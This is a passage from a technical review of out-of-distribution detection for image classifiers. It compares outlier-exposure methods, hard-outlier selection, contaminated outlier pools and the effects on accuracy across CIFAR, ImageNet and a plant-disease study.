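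Closeness alone explains little of the difference between these results, since the distance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the same in both directions. Ten outlier classes raised AUPR by 19 points when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. They hardly helped when CIFAR-100 was the ID data, even though they supplied up to ten times as many images. A likely reason is that the boundary around 100 ID classes is much longer, so ten kinds of outlier cover only a small part of it. This fits the theoretical results on coverage, in which near outliers help only on the sides of the data where they lie.

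### Outliers from the same classes as the test images

Closeness to the OOD test images also matters, and outliers are closest when they show the same unfamiliar classes as those images. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) studied this case in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. They give the example of a hospital that collects unlabelled X-rays every week, some of which may show a new disease. The detector can train on the whole batch, but without labels showing which images are new. In the main experiments, half of the possible outliers in each batch were actually ID images, which are as close to the ID data as possible.

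The simplest approach treats the entire batch as outliers and trains a network to tell it from the labelled ID data, stopping early to limit the damage from mislabelled images. The proposed method, ERD, instead trains several copies of a classifier. Each copy learns to give the whole batch one label, which differs from copy to copy, such as "cat" for the first and "dog" for the second. Networks tend to learn wrong labels last, so if training stops in time, these two copies still recognise a truck in the batch as a truck, because the labelled data contain many similar trucks. The labelled data contain no foxes, so one copy calls a fox a cat and the other calls it a dog. ERD flags images on which the copies disagree.

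For near-OOD tests, Țifrea and colleagues trained on half of a dataset's classes and used the other half as OOD data. The table gives AUROC on images that were not in the batch.

| Training | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without outliers | 92 | 80 | 78 |
| Outlier exposure | 85 | 82 | 74 |
| Whole batch as outliers | 81 | 85 | 66 |
| ERD | 95 | 89 | 81 |

Using the whole batch as outliers did worse than using no outliers on two of the three datasets, even though half of the batch showed exactly the classes the detector had to find. ERD used the same kind of batch and did better on all three, by as much as 15 points on CIFAR-100. The simple method could not separate the useful outliers well enough from the ID images.

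The simple method had an AUROC of 100% on three far-OOD tests, so the same mixture did no visible harm when the unfamiliar images were far from the ID data. Some of the difference between the far-OOD and near-OOD results comes from the tests themselves, because far-OOD images are easier to detect. But the ensemble without outliers scored between 84% and 97% on the far-OOD tests and between 78% and 92% on the near-OOD ones, while the simple method fell from 100% to between 66% and 85%. This suggests that ID images hidden among the outliers do more damage when the real outliers are close to the ID data.

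## Comparisons across outlier pools and test sets

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that proposed the methods, each using one outlier pool and one group of test sets. A few studies change the pool, the test sets or the team running the experiment, and many of the gains then shrink or disappear.

### The same methods on two outlier pools

Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with DOS and several older methods, first on 300K Random Images and then on ImageNet-RC, a larger pool of shrunken ImageNet images. They used the same network, number of epochs and batch size throughout. The table gives averages over six OOD test sets, with ID images as the positive class.

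| Loss | Choice of outliers | 300K Random Images, FPR95 | 300K Random Images, AUROC | ImageNet-RC, FPR95 | ImageNet-RC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Random (ordinary outlier exposure) | 47.1 | 90.1 | 10.0 | 97.3 |
| Energy | Random | 37.7 | 92.3 | 9.4 | 98.2 |
| Energy | Near the ID-OOD boundary (POEM) | 55.7 | 87.1 | 6.9 | 98.5 |
| Extra class | Random ("Share") | 39.9 | 92.0 | 7.6 | 98.4 |
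| Extra class | Hardest (NTOM) | 50.2 | 89.4 | 8.0 | 98.4 |
| Extra class | Hardest in each cluster (DOS) | 24.4 | 95.2 | 3.2 | 99.3 |

All three selection methods beat ordinary outlier exposure on ImageNet-RC, but only DOS beats it on 300K Random Images. However, ordinary exposure also uses a different loss from all three. The "Share" row from Jiang and colleagues is a cleaner control for NTOM and DOS because it uses the same extra-class loss as they do but picks outliers at random. On 300K Random Images, changing the loss alone lowers FPR95 by 7 points, about a third of DOS's lead over ordinary exposure.

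DOS lowers FPR95 relative to "Share" by 15.5 points on the first pool and 4.4 on the second. Its standard deviations over three runs were 1.4 and 0.15 points, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. NTOM raises FPR95 by 10 points on the first pool and makes almost no difference on the second. This fits the earlier evidence about near-duplicates, which are much rarer in ImageNet-RC.

The choice of pool mattered more than the choice of images within it. With random selection and the extra-class loss, switching the pool to ImageNet-RC cut FPR95 by 32 points, twice DOS's largest gain. With 300K Random Images, NTOM and POEM had a higher FPR95 than the 49.4% from a Mahalanobis-distance score on a classifier trained without outliers, although their AUROC was better.

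Jiang and colleagues attribute the weak results on 300K Random Images to its small size. That may be true of NTOM and POEM, which search the pool, but it is a poor explanation for random selection. In their experiment with ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the pool, cutting the pool to a quarter of its size (roughly 300,000 images) raised FPR95 only from 23.8% to 26.1% for ordinary outlier exposure, compared with 52.6% to 66.2% for NTOM.

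How the outlier images were made may matter as much as how many there are. With ImageNet-RC, every method in the table had an FPR95 of 0.1% or less on iSUN and on resized LSUN, the test set with the obvious artefacts. In the DivOE paper, ordinary outliers from Tiny ImageNet also brought FPR95 to zero on both sets. With 300K Random Images, it was about 40% on both. The first two pools consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the networks may have learned to recognise traces of the resizing.

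### Results on single test sets

The next table compares DOS with its random control on each test set. It gives FPR95.

| Test set | 300K Random Images, random | 300K Random Images, DOS | ImageNet-RC, random | ImageNet-RC, DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.8 | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.0 |
| LSUN, cropped | 28.5 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Textures | 47.7 | 34.9 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Places365 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 23.9 | 12.7 |
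| LSUN, resized | 38.1 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| iSUN | 42.2 | 10.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With 300K Random Images as the outlier pool, two-thirds of DOS's average gain comes from iSUN and resized LSUN. On the other four test sets, the average gain is about 8 points, compared with 15.5 across all six.

On Places365, DOS did worse than random selection and worse than ordinary outlier exposure, which had an FPR95 of 54.7%. The order was different for AUROC, with 88.6% for DOS, 87.3% for ordinary exposure and 88.7% for random selection. DOS therefore ranked scenes slightly better than ordinary exposure overall but mistook more of them for in-distribution images at the FPR95 threshold. With ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool, DOS beat random selection on Places365 by 11 points, so the result of this comparison depends on the pool.

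None of the six sets is near-OOD for CIFAR-100, so a change of pool is the only kind of robustness that this experiment tests.

### POEM in the hands of three groups

POEM is the boundary method with the most matched comparisons. Both results in each row below use the energy loss and differ only in how outliers are selected. The values are average FPR95.

| Experiment | ID data | Outlier pool | Random | POEM |
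|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | 37.7 | 55.7 |
| DivOE paper | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| DivOE paper | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | 66.9 | 67.8 |

The last two rows appear among the baselines in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues say they took most of their CIFAR-10 baselines from the DivOE paper, and their ImageNet-1K values match that paper too. Such reprints are common in this literature, so when two papers report the same baseline to the second decimal, both values usually come from the same experiment.

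A second group also found that POEM outperformed random selection, but only when the outlier pool was ImageNet-RC. POEM had no advantage with the two other ImageNet-based pools, and random selection did better with 300K Random Images. Pool size can't fully explain these differences, because ImageNet-21K is far larger than ImageNet-RC.

The first two rows also show how much one test set can change an average. The pool and methods are the same, yet every value in the second row is less than half the one above it. Jiang and colleagues removed a black border from the cropped LSUN images before testing. POEM had an FPR95 of 0.1% on that set, while the model that Ming and colleagues released had 49.9% on what appears to be the same set with the border left on. A fall of 49.8 points on one of six test sets lowers the average by 8.3 points, almost exactly the difference between 15.1% and 6.9%.

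### ImageNet photographs and a CLIP encoder

In the experiment with ten ImageNet classes, ordinary outlier exposure came within about 3 points of DOS's FPR95, and the two had nearly the same AUROC (96.7% and 96.8%). Ordinary exposure had the lower FPR95 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. With random outliers, the flattening loss worked better than the extra-class loss in this experiment, the reverse of the result on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images.

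When Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the pool from a quarter of the images to all of them, DOS's FPR95 stayed between 20.7% and 22.0%, which is good evidence that DOS doesn't need a huge pool. Its lead over random selection is harder to judge. Random selection's FPR95 was 26.1% with a quarter of the pool and 28.5% with all of it, but the values printed for the sizes in between are identical to each other and to a value in another row, so some may be copying errors.

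They also fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on the same ten classes and outliers.

| Training of the CLIP encoder | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 23.4 |
| No outliers, ODIN | 9.5 |
| Energy loss, random | 10.0 |
| Extra class, hardest (NTOM) | 7.4 |
| Extra class, random | 5.7 |
| Flattening, random | 4.1 |
| Extra class, DOS | 3.4 |

With CLIP, ODIN, a score that softens the class probabilities and slightly alters each image before measuring confidence, did better than energy training on outliers. The three extra-class methods rank in the same order as before, but the gaps between them are much smaller. Greedy selection did 24 points worse than random selection with a network trained from scratch, but less than 2 points worse with CLIP. DOS leads ordinary outlier exposure by 0.7 points, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the variation between runs for this test.

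### Re-runs by Choi, Chung and Jeong

Choi, Chung and Jeong (2023) report a broader comparison in *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning*, a revised version of the paper on semi-hard sampling. They ran other groups' methods on the same six test sets, two of them near-OOD. The table gives AUROC.

| Training | Outliers available | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
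|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | None | 91.55 | 79.78 |
| VOS | Synthetic features | 90.22 | 80.41 |
| NPOS | Synthetic features | 88.55 | 75.06 |
| NTOM | 300,000 | 92.49 | 75.58 |
| Ordinary outlier exposure | 30,000 | 95.41 | 81.96 |
| DivOE | 30,000 | 95.48 | 81.87 |
| Semi-hard sampling with two other changes | 30,000 | 96.70 | 85.59 |
| Energy loss | 30,000 | 96.81 | 86.07 |

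On CIFAR-100, NTOM and NPOS did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. VOS beat that classifier by less than a point on CIFAR-100 and trailed it by one point on CIFAR-10. DivOE performed the same as ordinary outlier exposure, although its original paper had reported a gain. DivOE did better with all 300,000 outliers (83.26% on CIFAR-100), but the comparison doesn't include ordinary exposure with the same pool, so the improvement may come from the larger pool.

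Choi and colleagues had an interest in these results, since their own method looks better when competing methods do poorly. They tuned their sampling range and two scores that need no outliers to get the best OOD detection, but they mention no such tuning for NTOM, VOS or NPOS.

NTOM may have done poorly partly because of how Choi and colleagues ran it. With only 300,000 images available, they drew 200,000 candidates and trained on half of them instead of the usual quarter, which makes the selection far less strict. When they ran NTOM with 30,000 images, AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to 63.57%. Its classification accuracy in that run was about 50%, compared with 76% for the base classifier, which suggests that training went badly. The comparison with ordinary exposure also involves two different losses and has no random control like "Share". Still, two groups have found that NTOM does worse than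 ordinary exposure on CIFAR-100 with 300K Random Images.

Choi and colleagues repeated the test on eleven sets, most of them far-OOD for CIFAR-100. NTOM still did worst, at 80.98%, compared with 84.34% for the energy score without outliers and 85.75% for ordinary exposure, so the near-OOD sets don't explain its failure. This benchmark is flawed when CIFAR-10 supplies the ID data, because one of its OOD sets, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. To score well on STL-10, a detector must reject images of cats, trucks and other classes that it should accept. Even the semi-hard method reached an AUROC of only 68.9% on it.

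The last row of the table is the least favorable to boundary methods. Fine-tuning with the energy loss on 30,000 ordinary outliers beat everything else in the table, including the proposed method applied to the flattening loss. Applying the proposed method's other changes to the energy loss added only 0.3 points.

But the energy loss did worse than flattening in both of Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, and in the DivOE paper its FPR95 was 4 to 5 points higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The training schedule can also reverse a result. Choi and colleagues tested Yao and colleagues' method, which blends pairs of outliers and builds on the energy loss. On CIFAR-100, it beat the plain energy loss when both were trained from scratch (83.09% against 81.54%) but did worse when both started from a trained classifier (82.49% against 86.07%).

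Synthetic outliers did worst when some classes had few training images. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, NPOS had an AUROC of 44.32%, which is worse than random guessing, and VOS had 70.72%. The energy score without outliers had 80.33%.

### Two sets of figures for VOS and NPOS

Liao and colleagues report CIFAR-100 results for the same two methods in their BOOD paper. Their average covers five test sets, none of them near-OOD.

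| Training | AUROC in the BOOD paper | AUROC in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 77.07 | 79.78 |
| VOS | 79.48 | 80.41 |
| NPOS | 85.90 | 75.06 |

NPOS is 9 points better than training without outliers in one paper and 5 points worse in the other, partly because the papers use different test sets. Within the BOOD paper alone, NPOS ranged from 97.8% on house numbers to 71.3% on Places365, where the energy score without outliers reached 76.0%.

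Differences in test sets probably can't explain the whole gap. The BOOD paper's NPOS figures average 86.0% on the four sets that both papers use (house numbers, textures, Places365 and LSUN). For the six-set average to fall to 75.06%, AUROC on the two near-OOD sets would have to be about 53%, barely better than guessing. Some of the gap more likely comes from differences in networks or settings. Choi and colleagues give few details of their NPOS runs and no classification accuracy, so it is hard to say which paper gives the fairer picture.

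### Near-OOD and far-OOD results in OpenOOD

The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues applies one protocol to every method, and recent papers such as *Mining the Shadows* (2026) still build on its tables. Among the methods in those tables that use real outliers, only MixOE moves the outliers closer to the in-distribution data. The table in this section gives AUROC. Its ImageNet-200 values come from Wan and colleagues, who used the same protocol.

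| ID data | Outliers | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None, MSP | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmoved | 88.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixOE | 81.0 | 76.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | None, MSP | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Unmoved | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | MixOE | 82.6 | 88.4 |

On near-OOD images, MixOE did worse than unmoved outliers on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and on ImageNet-200 it also did worse than training without outliers. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results by test set, and MixOE did worse than unmoved outliers on all five ImageNet-200 sets. Its FPR95 was 47.7% on NINCO, compared with 39.9% for unmoved outliers, and 68.3% on SSB-hard, compared with 64.7%.

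The near-OOD gains from ordinary outliers should also be rechecked. *Mining the Shadows* reports FPR95 on each test set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with OOD images as the positive class.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Near-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outlier exposure | 36.7 | 3.0 | 19.8 |
| MCD | 34.4 | 26.0 | 30.2 |

MCD, which trains two classifiers to disagree about outliers, does about as well as ordinary exposure on CIFAR-100. Ordinary exposure is ten points better on average, entirely because of Tiny ImageNet, which shares its source with the outliers. Tiny ImageNet's images are supposed to be difficult, yet the FPR95 on them was 3.0%, compared with 1.3% on house numbers and 24.7% on handwritten digits. This is hard to explain unless the network recognised the shared source.

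Far-OOD results are a poor guide to near-OOD results, even for methods that use no outliers. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found that pairing MSP with a second score meant for OOD detection helped a lot on far-OOD images but hardly at all on near-OOD ones.

### ID data and outliers from the same source

If the outliers come from the same dataset as the ID data, the network can't separate the two by resolution, cropping or compression and has to rely on what the images show. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, but their OOD test images came from other datasets (iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes).

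They compared ordinary outlier exposure with their own method, RecOE. RecOE learns one small set of feature directions that describes in-distribution images well and another that describes outliers well, then scores each test image by which set fits it better.

| ID data and outlier pool | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, outliers from ImageNet-21K | Ordinary exposure | 61.9 | 81.6 |
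| ImageNet-1K, outliers from ImageNet-21K | RecOE | 36.3 | 91.1 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, outliers from 800 others | Ordinary exposure | 69.2 | 85.8 |
| 100 ImageNet classes, outliers from 800 others | RecOE | 63.6 | 80.8 |

RecOE's 26-point lead in FPR95 shrank to under 6 points, and its lead in AUROC became a 5-point deficit. RecOE can lead on one measure and trail on the other because it rejected more OOD images at the usual threshold, but the ones it accepted ranked higher among the ID images. Shen and colleagues read the result as evidence that their method doesn't depend on a diverse pool, but the loss in AUROC suggests that it does.

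RecOE changes how the network uses outliers rather than which ones it sees, and the same-source test includes no boundary method. The result is still a reason for caution about boundary methods, because the 26-point gain over ordinary exposure is larger than nearly all the gains in the selection studies. DOS also beat ordinary exposure in a same-source test, with ten ID classes and 990 outlier classes from one dataset, but only by a small margin.

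### A test on diseased apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah's study of plant disease, applies outlier training outside the usual datasets. Its classifier labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The 1,600 training outliers come from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them. These images are not necessarily hard for the leaf classifier. The table gives AUROC.

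| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no outliers | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no outliers | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary outlier exposure | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy loss | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Extra class | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Training on outliers clearly improved detection on flowers, which Shah counts as near-OOD. But replacing the softmax with separate outputs, without any outliers, achieved over 90% of the gain from ordinary outlier exposure on the same test set. The baseline is also uncertain, because its AUROC on flowers is 0.58 in the text and 0.415 in the table. The two values add up to almost one, so one of them may have the ranking reversed.

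Shah sets the extra-class result aside as an upper bound because the method uses labelled outliers. But ordinary exposure and the energy loss use the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The extra-class network differs in starting from general ImageNet weights instead of the finished leaf classifier and in using separate outputs. With the same outliers, these choices raised AUROC on flowers from 82.6% to 99.9%.

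The study has no run with an ordinary outlier pool, so it can't show whether hard outliers worked better than random ones. It also leaves out the hardest realistic case, a leaf disease missing from the training data. Shah had removed the rarer diseases to simplify the task, and images of them might have served as this test. Cars were about as difficult as flowers for most of the methods, so images that a person would consider closer to the training data aren't always harder for the network to detect.

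### Where gains repeat, and what remains untested

Training on ordinary real outliers instead of none is the only change covered here that several groups have found to improve detection with different pools, networks and subjects. The evidence for it is weakest on ImageNet-200, where far-OOD AUROC fell. Choosing outliers purely because they are hard or near the ID-OOD boundary has helped much less consistently. Greedy selection did no better than a matched random draw on any of Jiang and colleagues' three pools, and POEM's gain was repeated on only one pool.

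Hard outliers that are also varied have done better. DOS beat its random control on all three outlier pools and with two very different kinds of network. These results all come from the paper that introduced DOS, whose test sets were mostly scenes, textures and house numbers. Repeating the comparison independently on near-OOD images would be more useful than adding another outlier pool.

Several explanations are also hard to separate, because ImageNet-RC differs from 300K Random Images in size, in how its images were shrunk and in how many of them resemble CIFAR classes. None of these studies cuts ImageNet-RC down to 300,000 images, which would isolate the effect of size, or removes the images that resemble CIFAR classes from 300K Random Images, which would isolate the effect of those images.

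None of them tests a boundary method with ID images, outliers and OOD images from separate classes of a single dataset either. MixOE's experiments on held-out species took the ID and OOD images from one source but the outliers from the web. The ImageNet tests of DOS took the ID images and outliers from one source but the OOD images from others. If all three came from the same source, a detector could not benefit from recognising an image's source.

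## Effects on classification accuracy and robustness

Outlier exposure can reduce a classifier's accuracy on ID images, because outliers often share features with them. For example, training a network to give low-confidence predictions on images of foxes can also lower its confidence on images of cats.

A simplified network shows why. Suppose the logit for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ holds the image's features and $w_c$ the weights for that class, and only the weights change during training. One step on an outlier $x'$ with the flattening loss and learning rate $\eta$ then changes the logit of an ID image $x$ by

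$$\Delta f_c(x) = -\eta\,\Big(p_c(x') - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\;\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x)$$

The bracket is the slope of the flattening loss, and the product of the features is large when the network gives the two images similar features. For the fox in the earlier example, the slope on "cat" was 0.62. If the product of the fox's features with those of a real cat photograph is 0.9 and $\eta = 1$, the step lowers the cat photograph's "cat" logit by 0.56 and raises its "truck" and "ship" logits by 0.22 each. A gravel photograph with a "cat" probability of 0.30 and a product of 0.1 lowers the cat photograph's "cat" logit by only 0.005. Boundary outliers tend to be harder and more similar to ID images, so they should harm classification more.

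A classifier can become less confident without becoming less accurate. For an ideal classifier, the chance that an image is an outlier adds the same amount to every class's probability, so the most likely class stays the same. But real networks have limited data and capacity, and they can misclassify an image when the correct class has only a small lead.

### Energy before and after exposure

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on long-tailed CIFAR-10, with textures as the OOD images. The table shows average negative energy, which should be higher for ID images. Distillation is a way to preserve what the original classifier learned.

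| Training | ID images | OOD images | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 8.71 | 6.05 | 2.66 | 65.74 |
| Outlier exposure | 3.36 | 2.34 | 1.02 | 73.44 |
| Outlier exposure with distillation | 6.23 | 2.45 | 3.78 | 79.40 |

Outlier exposure lowered negative energy for both textures and ID images, and by more for ID images. Ten logits of zero, which give every class the same probability, have a negative energy of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, close to the average for textures. If nine of an ID image's logits were zero, its top probability would be 0.69 at a negative energy of 3.36 and above 0.99 at 8.71.

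The gap between the average in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores shrank by more than half, but AUROC rose by almost eight points. This can happen because AUROC depends on how often an ID image scores higher than an OOD image, regardless of the size of the difference.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | Gap between averages | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14, 9, 3 | 10, 4, 4 | 2.67 | 5 of 9 |
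| After | 4, 3.5, 2.5 | 3, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 8 of 9 |

The scores within each group moved closer together, so the groups overlap less even though the gap between them is smaller. If the energies in both groups were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the published values would imply that this standard deviation fell from about 4.6 to 1.2.

That calculation assumes that the AUROC values come from the energy score, but Choi and colleagues don't say which score they used. If the values come from MSP, the energy gap matters even less, because MSP depends only on differences between an image's logits. The AUROC values are also well below the 93.9% that the complete method reaches on textures elsewhere in the paper, so they may come from a different score or training run.

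Exposure affected the rare classes most. Choi and colleagues summed the negative energy of all test images that the network assigned to each class. For the two most common classes, the total fell by half, from 29,430 to 14,790. For the two rarest, it fell by 87%, from 10,280 to 1,350. The common classes' total was 2.9 times the rare classes' total before exposure and 11 times afterwards. (The paper's ratios are lower by one because they measure only the excess over the rare classes' total.) These totals fall when the network is less confident or when it predicts a class less often. In either case, the few training images of a rare class do little to counteract the outlier loss.

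### The weight of the outlier loss and distillation

The distillation method keeps a frozen copy of the original classifier as a teacher and trains the new network to match its outputs. It divides both networks' logits by a temperature of 4 before applying softmax. If the teacher's logits for a cat photograph are 8, 4, 0 and 0, its ordinary probabilities are 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The softened probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, which contain more information about how the original network related the classes.

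The next table shows accuracy and AUROC for different weights $\lambda$ on the outlier loss. The AUROC in the first row appears to come from the energy score, although the paper labels it MSP.

| $\lambda$ | Distillation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 93.69 | 91.55 | 75.69 | 79.78 |
| 0.5 | No | 93.12 | 95.41 | 73.86 | 81.96 |
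| 5 | No | 92.49 | 95.81 | 72.20 | 82.88 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 93.73 | 94.28 | 75.55 | 80.16 |
| 1 | Yes | 93.71 | 95.47 | 75.43 | 81.99 |
| 5 | Yes | 93.39 | 96.47 | 74.20 | 84.56 |
| 10 | Yes | 92.90 | 96.34 | 73.10 | 84.58 |

With distillation, a higher weight still trades accuracy for detection, but much less accuracy is lost for similar detection performance. A weight of 1 gives almost the same AUROC as ordinary exposure at 0.5, and it recovers all of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 of the 1.8 points lost on CIFAR-100. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 lowers accuracy without improving detection.

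The cost of exposure was larger on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 73.28% to 69.73%.

| Training | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 73.28 | 80.33 | 40.22 | 64.08 |
| Flattening loss | 69.73 | 85.11 | 38.93 | 68.61 |
| Flattening loss with distillation | 74.79 | 90.10 | 39.59 | 72.80 |
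| Energy loss | 74.77 | 91.86 | 40.54 | 76.33 |

Distillation more than made up for the drop in accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 and recovered about half of it on long-tailed CIFAR-100, even though those runs used an outlier weight of 5 instead of 0.5. Some of the gain over the original classifier may come from the 20 extra epochs of training, since the paper includes no run with fine-tuning on ID data alone.

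Models trained with the energy loss matched or beat the original accuracy without distillation. Training on outliers therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and much of the drop here comes from the flattening loss.

### Accuracy with closer outliers

In Choi and colleagues' experiment on outlier hardness, accuracy generally fell as the outliers got harder. Wan and colleagues make a broader comparison, reporting the accuracy of several methods under the OpenOOD protocol. Besides MixOE, they include DOE, which transforms outliers to make them harder, and DAL, Wang and colleagues' method of training on the worst nearby outlier distribution.

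| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 95.06 | 77.25 | 86.37 |
| Ordinary outliers | 94.63 | 76.84 | 85.78 |
| MixOE | 94.55 | 75.13 | 85.73 |
| DOE | 94.32 | 75.69 | 79.87 |
| DAL | 92.95 | 75.60 | 86.18 |

Ordinary outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about half a point on each dataset. MixOE, DOE and DAL, which make outliers harder or more ID-like, lowered it further on both CIFAR datasets, though MixOE's additional drop on CIFAR-10 is too small to be meaningful. On ImageNet-200, DOE lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3.1 between runs, while DAL was more accurate than ordinary outlier exposure. The methods also differ in how they train, so the outliers' closeness to the ID data may not be the only cause of these results. MixOE had also raised accuracy on the fine-grained datasets it was originally tested on.

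### Blurred, noisy and unfamiliar versions of known classes

Accuracy tests usually use images from the same source as the training data. In practice, a classifier must also recognise, for example, a cat in fog or in a photograph from another camera. Such images have a covariate shift, meaning that their appearance has changed but the correct label is still the same.

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. They tested both on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog, and on CINIC-10 and STL-10 (excluding its monkey class), which contain the same classes from other sources. Outlier exposure cut accuracy by over 10% across these datasets, averaged over three runs. It also improved detection on most OOD test sets, so measuring detection alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

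Li and colleagues blame the training goal, which makes the network uncertain over a large and varied set of images. The outliers came from ImageNet, and CINIC-10 and STL-10 also include ImageNet photographs, so the network may also have learned to treat the look of those photographs as a sign of an outlier. The shared source can't explain the result on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

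Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *The Best of Both Worlds* that even minor noise can sharply reduce the classification accuracy of leading OOD detectors. They attribute this to a conflict between sensitivity to new classes and robustness to changes in appearance, and propose separating the uncertainty objectives to avoid it.

Li and colleagues used ordinary outliers, and there doesn't seem to be a published version of their test with boundary outliers. ATOM's tests used corrupted OOD images, not corrupted ID ones. Boundary outliers could plausibly do more harm than ordinary ones, since a blurred cat has lost some of the details that distinguish it from a fox. But methods that blend outliers with ID images might do less harm, because they also train the network to recognise partly hidden objects.

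### ID images hidden in the outlier pool

ID images hidden in the outlier pool probably explain some of the failures of hard-outlier selection, and they can be common. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that around 15% of Tiny ImageNet's test images show CIFAR-10 classes, including six breeds of dog and three kinds of cat. Several experiments described earlier used Tiny ImageNet as an outlier pool.

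They also moved these images to the ID side of the test. MCD, which trains on outliers, had an FPR95 of 0.01% when it had to reject every Tiny ImageNet image, but 68.6% when it had to accept the cats and dogs among them. This suggests that it had learned to recognise an image's source more than its content.

Choosing near outliers increases contamination. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 images in a pool show known classes. A random selection is 10% contaminated, but if all 10,000 are among the hardest 20,000, a training set made up of those 20,000 is 50% contaminated.

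Yang and colleagues' remedy, UDG, groups labelled ID images and unlabelled pool images by their features at every epoch. If one class makes up a large enough share of a group, UDG adds the group's unlabelled images to that class. It treats the remaining unlabelled images as outliers. With a cutoff of 80%, in a group of 85 labelled cats and 15 unlabelled images, UDG would label all 15 as cats, even if some were foxes.

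*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (PSA) instead compares each pool image's negative energy with the labelled images' values. For CIFAR-10, PSA treats pool images above the 90th percentile of those values as ID examples and pool images below the 30th as outliers. It discards the rest, then trains a new network on the final selection. The table shows averages over six test sets, with ID images as the positive class and Tiny ImageNet as the pool. ET-OOD is an earlier method that groups images using optimal transport.

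| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 46.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Ordinary exposure on the whole pool | 50.5 | 88.9 | n/a | 80.1 | 78.5 | n/a |
| UDG | 36.2 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| ET-OOD | 22.8 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 70.8 |
| PSA | 13.1 | 97.5 | 94.5 | 60.4 | 84.5 | 73.0 |

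On CIFAR-10, ordinary exposure to the contaminated pool made detection worse than using no outliers, while PSA cut FPR95 to about a quarter of ordinary exposure's and kept the original accuracy. PSA also gets extra ID examples and uses an extra loss, so sorting doesn't account for the whole improvement. A better control is PSA without the discarded group, which had an FPR95 of 20.5%.

The paper's counts imply that about 10,800 of the 100,000 pool images showed CIFAR-10 classes and that about 6,400 of these remained in PSA's outlier set. They made up 7% of the set, so a detector can apparently tolerate some contamination.

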